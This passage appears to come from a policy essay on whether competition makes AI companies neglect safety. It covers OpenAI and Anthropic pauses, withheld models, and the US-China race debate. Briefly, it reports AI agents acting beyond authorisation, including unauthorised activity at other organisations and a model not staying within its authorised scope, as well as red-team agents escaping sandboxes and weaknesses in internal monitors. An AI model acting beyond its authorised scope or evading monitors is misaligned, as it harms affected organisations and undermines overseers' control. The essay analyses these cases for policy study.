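OpenAI's April 2025 clause allows adjustments, but it isn't evidence that the company has made any. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so outsiders at least know what to look for. When it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so the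 clause may not survive.

### Testing time and narrower promises

In the same 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up. It said it would continue to have experts examine models in depth.

Automated tests can replace careful work with quick work, or they can check more things than people could. Determining which happened would require knowing how much expert time each model received before and after the change, and whether that time fell when a rival released a better model. The faster schedule is consistent with racing, but also with the technology having become easier to improve.

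According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, in 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days late. Its policy required a round every three months, and it then extended the interval to six. A suspicious reader might conclude that the company halved the frequency of its testing after missing a deadline. Anthropic said that the extra three days had allowed better testing and that the longer interval would prevent rushed work.

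In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself and judged that the risk was low. Haste could explain the omission, but so could inexperience with a new method.

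A change in May 2025 looks more like a response to competitive pressure. Anthropic's third security standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the threats it had to withstand. A revised footnote, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards to a model that same month. One would expect a company that didn't want to delay a release to narrow a requirement just as it was about to apply. But stopping a skilled insider is very hard, so a company with no competitors might have made the same change to avoid missing its own standard.

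Companies have sometimes finished safety work early. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It completed the system on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside inspection would be, but it doesn't fit the view that safety work always gives way to competition.

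Competition may better explain what happened to another promise, to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to place a team of six inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they gave less access than Altman had promised.

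The pledge spread quickly from one company to the other, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* found that neither had fully delivered on it, partly because both had intellectual property to protect. The part that exposed trade secrets proved the hardest to honour. A company without rivals would have fewer secrets to keep from inspectors.

### Pauses after accidents

Anthropic held back a model before the pauses of the summer and autumn. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*). If Amodei is right about the lost lead, this delay was longer and set the company back more than any that made headlines later. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,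 accepts that Anthropic's cautious choices have set it back considerably, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them.

OpenAI paused twice. In August, it announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for its new safeguards: its AI agents had been involved in a security incident at another company, Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's critical level of hacking ability. Constantin reports that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, which continued after training restarted.

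Anthropic, which had suffered incidents of its own, announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI told the news agency ANI that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding what they were doing.

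In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (October 2026).

OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company cited the pause as a decision made for safety without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI was arguing for common standards at the time, so it had an interest in presenting itself as a company whose caution had put it at a disadvantage. But its word is not the only evidence that it stopped even though its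 rivals had not agreed to.

Accidents explain both pauses well, and the threat of legal action may have added pressure. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any of them might sue. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that labs whose models cause damage would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. A company in OpenAI's position could have paused out of self-interest alone.

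A pause counts against the claim that no company will ever stop, even if the company paused for selfish reasons. But the motive matters to anyone who hopes that a company would also stop when the danger falls on other people and nobody is likely to sue.

### Models kept back from the public

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It added that new requirements, including stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, slow the company's releases.

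In this case, the technical problem and the safety problem are almost the same. Few businesses want an agent that does things they haven't authorised, so a company competing for customers has a commercial reason to fix the fault before release. Yet OpenAI could have released the model with a warning and repaired it later, as software companies often do. Its decision not to do so weakens the prediction that competitive pressure will make companies release models whatever the tests find.

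ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave similar reasons for a delay, citing safety and security, while implying that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. The delay is hard to weigh as evidence without an independent account of what was wrong with the model.

Holding back a release also slows a race less than it may seem, because the company can still use the model in its own research. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe worries inside the two companies. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to continue training new ones.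 An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Some of the employees feared that their executives would put profit first. Their fear deserves attention because they know the companies from the inside, but it is a forecast of what executives will do. Spokespeople for both companies said that releases might slow.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's next decision is harder to explain by accidents. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and WPXI reports that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced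 AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was now transferring more than 100 others. Many race models describe a choice between spending resources on speed and spending them on safety, so this is close to a direct observation of that choice. Anthropic shifted resources toward safety, the opposite of what the models lead people to fear.

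Anthropic's competitors had not stopped. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a site that reposts commentary.

It is harder to establish how much the delay set Anthropic back. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new training begin. There is some corroboration in the share prospectus that Anthropic had filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing, in which it told investors that it had recently delayed a new model's pretraining for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even the sceptical writer at Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

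The reference to theft suggests a competitive motive as well. A competitor that stole the weights would get most of the benefit of Anthropic's spending on the model, so a company that was racing would also want better security. That motive can't explain the part of the delay devoted to alignment, but Anthropic hasn't said how the six weeks are split between security and alignment.

Anthropic's customers also noticed little of the delay. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two other models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but the rise doesn't show that they liked it, because an index provider was adding the stock that day, which required some funds to buy it.

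As Amodei says, six weeks is a substantial part of a lead of a few months. But it is small compared with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. If the company kept up the doubled pace for a year but made no progress for six weeks of it, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far as in a full year at the old pace. The delay may be a real sacrifice relative to Google and OpenAI without slowing development enough for safety work to keep up.

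### Which predictions have failed

OpenAI stopped training in September without an agreement from its rivals to slow down, and Anthropic delayed a model in November while Google was releasing new ones. It is therefore false that no company will ever stop, or that no company will slow down until its rivals agree to. Anyone who argues for a policy from either claim now has to explain these cases.

A prediction about longer stops still holds up. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic's pretraining delay was due to last about six weeks. By Amodei's account, even the four months for which Anthropic held back Mythos used up only part of its lead. No leading company has stopped long enough to fall clearly behind and then stayed stopped. Until one does, the record can't show what a company would do if safety required it to give up its place among the leaders.

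Companies also still take fewer precautions on their own than they say the whole industry should take. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. It wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment, so the company may lengthen it. But if Anthropic thinks 60 days is the right precaution, the 46-day difference roughly measures how much caution it gives up because of competition. This is racing in the strict sense, and a company can do it while also making real sacrifices.

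thezvi reproduces a list of Anthropic's conduct by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Most of this would look the same at an ambitious company with no rivals. The list also includes a comment from Anthropic that does refer to competition, "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real", although he thinks a company can counteract it by setting an example that others feel obliged to follow.

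There is little evidence so far that such examples slow anyone down. Rivals have copied frameworks and pledges, and on 22 November OpenAI published internal measurements of its models' progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admitted that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the figures. None of this shows one company slowing down because another had. OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents, and Google's releases continued.

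Some of the open cases will be better tests. If OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra soon after a rival overtakes it, and can't point to new evidence that the model stays within its limits, that would strongly support the race models. So would Anthropic starting its delayed training in January with the security work unfinished.

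## Does competition with China justify faster development?

One reason Amodei gave for opposing a halt to AI development was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Other Americans share this fear but go further, concluding that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can.

### The argument for acceleration

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for beating China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War, when it defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 of its own soldiers. Such a lead, he wrote, might let a country destroy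 a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan called "Winning the Race". According to the summary in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as permission for industry to move as fast as it wants.

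Officials have made the case for speed more bluntly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. In September 2026, Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown on the grounds that China would catch up, TechRadar reported.

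These people don't all argue in the same way, but the case for acceleration needs roughly four premises:

1. China is racing to build the most powerful AI.
2. China would carry on if the United States stopped.
3. Whoever wins will have a lasting advantage.
4. The way to win is to develop AI faster.

The argument also depends on the value judgment that a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one. Aschenbrenner defends this by pointing to the Chinese government's record of repression. He adds that nobody knows for certain which values are right, so societies must be able to correct their mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could end that ability, because obedient robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

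Aschenbrenner and the administration have different races in mind. His is a race to superintelligence, after which the winner could dominate everyone else. The administration argues on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. A country could win that race by selling more chips and software abroad, even if its best model were no better than China's. The plan's full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), identifies today's bottleneck as slow adoption by large organisations rather than a shortage of models. Someone could agree with that without wanting the next frontier model to arrive sooner.

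### Catching up is not the same as seeking superintelligence

Most of the evidence about China concerns how close it is to the United States. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could compete despite American export controls. It could make chips with a 7-nanometre process, which is older than the best but good enough for AI, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip was two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. (Arbel and Tokson claim that it added more than the whole American grid in 2024 alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and Aschenbrenner's is much more plausible.)

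Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate of the overall gap is six or seven months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

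Part of this progress comes from copying. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. A company might do this because it wants superintelligence, or equally because it wants a good, cheap product to sell. A short lag and extensive copying therefore don't show what Chinese developers would attempt if they were ahead and had nobody to copy.

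China's demand for chips is just as ambiguous, since any country with a large AI industry wants them. Supply also depends on American policy, which keeps changing. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington itself has not consistently been racing. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new restrictions among the threats to the two countries' fragile détente.

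### What China appears to want

Chinese policy documents set ambitious goals for AI, but they are mostly about things other than superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focused on the use of AI and set a target of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027. China could meet both goals without building a superintelligence.

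Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a step on the way to superintelligence. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (a little over $50 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The list of Anthropic's conduct that thezvi reproduced in 2026 included $500 billion of computing deals. The two figures count different things, but they aren't evidence that Chinese companies are spending on the scale of an all-out race.

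Rendall and colleagues found in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also saw less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of those actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Technology companies, which stand to gain from lighter regulation, do much of the lobbying.

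All these authors oppose racing, and a secret programme would leave little public trace. But people who recommend a dangerous policy because of a rival's programme need some evidence that the programme exists. Aschenbrenner did not claim to have any. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", and recommended acting on the assumption that it would. He expected the party to take note as AI began to automate software engineering and bring in huge revenues. More than two years later, Chinese companies were competing hard and some were aiming for superintelligence, but there was still no public sign of a national drive to build it.

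### Beijing's answer to pacing

Beijing reacted angrily when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. It described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation and malicious competition served no one's interests, TechRadar reported.

This response is weak evidence that China will keep racing. Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". A government would object to that claim whether or not it was willing to slow down. Beijing hadn't received an offer for both countries to slow on equal terms, so nobody knows how it would have answered one.

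Beijing has been friendlier towards direct talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments, and Guo said afterwards that the countries should work together on both developing and governing AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. In September the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway".

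The United States calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, and Guo kept calling the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence, so the wording is not evidence that Beijing has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

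At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech earlier that month in which Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences.

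None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Two countries could keep humans in charge of their weapons and still race to build better models. China also has commercial reasons to sound cooperative. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* urges the two countries to move past "zero-sum thinking" and also praises the business that Nvidia and other American companies do with Chinese partners. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that talking could help each government understand the risks. The talks suggest that Beijing is willing to discuss the dangers of AI, but they don't show whether it would accept slower progress.

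### What an American slowdown would do

Nobody has tested whether China would carry on if America stopped, because the American industry as a whole has never slowed down. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted only weeks, while other American companies kept going. Chinese companies would probably continue for a while, if only to win customers, but they might not be able to continue at the same speed.

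Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and American ones stop for a year. If the Chinese developers keep their present pace, they catch up after six months and finish the year six months ahead. If they progress at only half that pace without new American models to learn from, they catch up just as the year ends. The half-pace figure is hypothetical, but ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would roughly double without American work to follow, which suggests that Chinese developers depend on it.

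Trump is right that the United States could lose its lead if it halted development for a long time. Even if China isn't aiming for superintelligence, it would overtake a country that had stopped just by continuing to compete commercially. This gives advocates of acceleration a good argument against stopping alone for a year, but there are other options besides that and going as fast as possible.

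### How long would a lead last?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the race both as a description of the world and as a guide to policy. Their first descriptive objection is that AI has no finish line. The Action Plan compares the contest to the space race, which had a clear end when someone planted a flag on the Moon. Military AI capabilities accumulate steadily, and the side that is behind keeps working. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted.

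The lack of a finish line is a good objection to the metaphor, but Aschenbrenner's argument requires only that the leader could at some point disarm its rival. He proposes that the United States, once it was clearly going to win, offer China a deal rather than conquer it. The United States would stay out of Chinese affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on its spread. China would agree because it had no other choice, so the deal depends on a power much like the one Arbel and Tokson describe. They think politicians who want that power should say so openly instead of talking about winning a race.

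Arbel and Tokson's other main objection is that knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 quiet, but releasing the model proved that training models to reason at length would work, so rivals knew where to put their effort. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its followers too. In a serious race between states, Arbel and Tokson expect spies to steal whatever doesn't leak.

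In some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, Arbel and Tokson note that leaders have stayed ahead for decades because rivals need factories, huge investment and skills that nobody can write down. An AI lead may also last to the extent that it depends on chips. Arbel and Tokson believe that much of the American lead depended on computing power before o1, and that the new way of training shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves.

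Arbel and Tokson find the economic case for racing even weaker. Customers switch between models according to price and convenience, and few AI products become more valuable as more people use them, the way a social network does. An early leader would therefore struggle to lock customers in. They admit there are good arguments on both sides of this question, and they still think an American lead is worth having. But they see no reason to treat it differently from a lead in any other industry, where governments weigh the benefits of leaving companies unregulated against the drawbacks.

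### If AI improves itself

A lead could last much longer if AI systems began to do AI research and improve each other. Arbel and Tokson reply that the gains would have to grow exponentially to give anyone a durable advantage. They think diminishing returns are more likely, as progress runs into limits on hardware and electricity, and China is good at building power stations. In their view, competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began improving themselves.

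An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this reply achieves. Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles every six months and China is six months behind. The American system is then always twice as capable. Now suppose that, beyond a certain level, AI does most of the research and the doubling time falls to one month. The United States reaches that level first and doubles its capability six times before China gets there, so its system is then 64 times as capable. That ratio holds while both sides keep doubling every month, even though China is still only six months behind.

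If returns then diminish and doubling again takes six months, the ratio falls back to two. Arbel and Tokson would be right that the lead was temporary, but the leader would have been far ahead for a time and might have used that time to do something the rival couldn't reverse. Aschenbrenner's case depends on this possibility, which later diminishing returns don't rule out.

Writers also disagree about whether the leader could use its advantage to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find every submarine and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a first strike would have to work almost perfectly, yet nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. He adds that the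 defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off any network. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge economic and military advantage from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon's argument is convincing for AI that resembles a very good team of engineers. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can know whether a true superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and they compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That uncertainty lends some support to Aschenbrenner's worry, but it equally undermines confidence that the country that built such a system would control it.

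### Is speed the way to win?

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States may need to slow down at a critical moment on the way to superintelligence, perhaps by delaying for six months or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. He argues that a two-year lead would leave time for this, but that with only a two-month lead the country would "almost certainly race, no holds barred". He therefore treats the danger of losing control of AI as a reason to build a big lead now, so that the country can go slowly later.

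A lead improves safety only if whoever has it is willing to slow down and use the time to make AI safer. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment suggests that he, at least, would not be. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The Action Plan does include programmes to understand, control and test AI systems, so the administration hasn't ignored the problem altogether, but funding this research doesn't commit it to waiting for the results.

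The present lead also falls well short of what Aschenbrenner wanted. If it is six or seven months, his six-month delay would use up almost all of it. Hurrying, as an advocate of acceleration might urge in response, widens the lead only if China doesn't speed up too. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese spies to take the key algorithms unless American labs became much more secure, and warned that America would otherwise "completely surrender" its advantage. Arbel and Tokson agree with him on this point, though they favour very different policies.

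If American labs leak badly, faster research helps China almost as much as it helps the United States. If they can stop the leaks, better security would widen the American lead without faster development. Either way, security is a better first step than speed, and it was Aschenbrenner's own most urgent demand. The Action Plan similarly calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips. A government could improve security and enforce export controls without asking any developer to do less safety work, so neither measure requires racing in the strict sense.

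Rendall and colleagues find other gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He assumes that China would stand by while the United States approached a decisive advantage, even though states have sometimes started wars to prevent a rival from gaining one. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, discusses this danger. Aschenbrenner also says little about how superintelligence might affect American politics, though if obedient machines could keep a dictator in power in Beijing, they could do the same in Washington.

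### The case that racing is reckless

Arbel and Tokson's objections so far concern whether anyone can win the race, but their normative objections would matter even if someone could. They argue that a race rewards haste and gives companies an excuse to neglect safety. A country that thought its rival was about to neutralise its defences might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Commanders under pressure to keep up would hand more decisions to machines, as both sides in the war in Ukraine have done with drones that pick their own targets. Arbel and Tokson also worry that talk of a race helps to create one.

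They most harshly criticize a race to superintelligence before anyone can reliably align it, which they call "collective suicide with extra steps". They would prefer the United States to compete by offering the most useful and reliable AI, and to regulate AI as it regulates drugs or cars.

Arbel and Tokson expect that, without an official race against China, companies would balance safety and profit more carefully, if only to avoid lawsuits. This is a weakness in these objections, because companies would still compete with each other, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tied some of their precautions to what rivals do. Dropping the talk of a race with China would remove one excuse for haste but leave much of the commercial pressure in place.

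Advocates of acceleration can also grant that racing is dangerous but argue that losing would be worse. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed a similar attitude.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that reply by considering only the interests of the country that races. A misaligned system or a nuclear war would harm the winner along with everyone else. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, so they expect cooperation to bring most of the hoped-for benefits of racing at much lower risk. By their argument, even a government that cared only about people within its borders should not race.

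If they are right, a well-informed Chinese government would also have reason to hold back. But a Chinese leadership that mistakenly expected the winner to dominate the world could race against its own interests, and so could an American one. The conclusion also depends on a rival willing to cooperate.

### Would faster arrival be safer?

One argument for faster development doesn't depend on beating anyone. In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when no country knows what the others have or what they intend to do with it. She builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures look threatening to the other and provoke a response that leaves both less safe. Uncertainty worsens the dilemma because a government that can't tell defence from attack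 will assume the worst.

Kreps's example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's abilities and limits and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the important progress is in code and data that outsiders never see. Kreps concludes that a quick transition could be safer than a long one, provided governments can watch each other's progress through published tests and measures of computing power.

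She also expects AGI itself to help once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might play out and how a rival would interpret each move. If their systems gave roughly similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to end up in a war that neither side wanted. She imagines governments and companies building their own systems and agreeing on common formats and ways of testing them, rather than the United Nations running one.

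Her nuclear example doesn't quite support the conclusion. The dangerous years began when the bomb arrived and lasted until long after both sides had it. If AGI followed the same pattern, developing it faster would start the dangerous period sooner without shortening it.

Faster development may also make each year more dangerous. Suppose the wait for AGI carries a 1% risk of a major war each year. Over 20 years, the total risk is about 18%. Cutting the wait to 10 years lowers the total if the yearly risk stays the same, but if haste raises the yearly risk to 3%, the total rises to about 26%. Halving the wait reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk less than doubles.

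Much of the benefit in Kreps's argument comes from transparency, which a race tends to destroy. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make countries more secretive. Kreps accepts that disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage against one that hides it. She names China as a country that might prefer to hide its progress, but hopes governments can disclose theirs in small, verifiable steps.

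She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty to shorten. In the next chapter of the same volume, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, faster development could shorten that period only slightly, and there is much less time to put in place the safety standards that he thinks the world needs first. He also argues that fierce competition is already making companies cut corners.

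Kreps recommends that countries move "quickly but thoughtfully" and treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. Her argument may justify faster progress while countries observe each other's work, but it does not support a race to build AGI first and keep the results from China.

### If China is racing, how fast should America go?

There is good evidence that China is catching up and that some of its companies want superintelligence, but little public evidence that its government has made superintelligence a national goal. Chinese developers would plausibly carry on without America, though probably more slowly. A lasting commercial victory looks unlikely for either side, but a lasting military one remains possible if AI can rapidly improve itself and the leader can exploit the gap before it closes. The claim that speed is the way to win has the least support of these four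 claims, because much of what one side learns soon reaches the other.

Even if China is racing, that does not settle American policy, including for someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner about how terrible a Chinese victory would be. In the earlier invented example, a side's own safe win was worth 100, and the risk of disaster was 50% if both sides raced and 10% if both went slowly. Suppose a rival's win is now worth nothing, the same as a disaster. Against a rival that will race whatever happens, racing scores 0.5 × 50 = 25 and going slowly scores 0, so racing is far better. But if the rival would copy a slowdown, going slowly scores 0.9 × 50 = 45. For someone unsure which kind of rival they face, going slowly scores better on average if the chance of copying is above 25/45, or about 56%. When a rival's win was worth 40, a one-in-five chance of copying was enough.

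Aschenbrenner's fears about a Chinese victory therefore raise the amount of trust that a slowdown requires, but they don't make the rival's response irrelevant.

The example also allows only two speeds, while a real government can choose any speed in between. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, the United States may be able to do so at well below full speed. If every American developer had accepted a delay of about six weeks, as Anthropic did, and Chinese developers had kept up their full pace, the United States would have lost less than a quarter of a lead of six or seven months.

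## Does a race justify a pause?

People who want to stop frontier development often expect competing developers to keep going, as do people who want to speed it up. Those who favour a pause conclude from this that somebody has to stop all the developers.

### The 2023 letter

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange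 one quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

If the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, each had reason to keep racing whatever the others did. A request to pause was then unlikely to stop them, even if it was addressed to all of them at once, and only the government moratorium would have helped. The request makes more sense if the labs were in a stag hunt, because each would then have stopped if it trusted the others to, and verification could have supplied some of that trust.

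The labs didn't pause. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop them, and that executives had carried on because they were in a "race to the bottom". He may be right about the race, but an executive who saw no great danger in a successor to GPT-4 would have ignored the letter even without a rival.

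### From a pause to a prohibition

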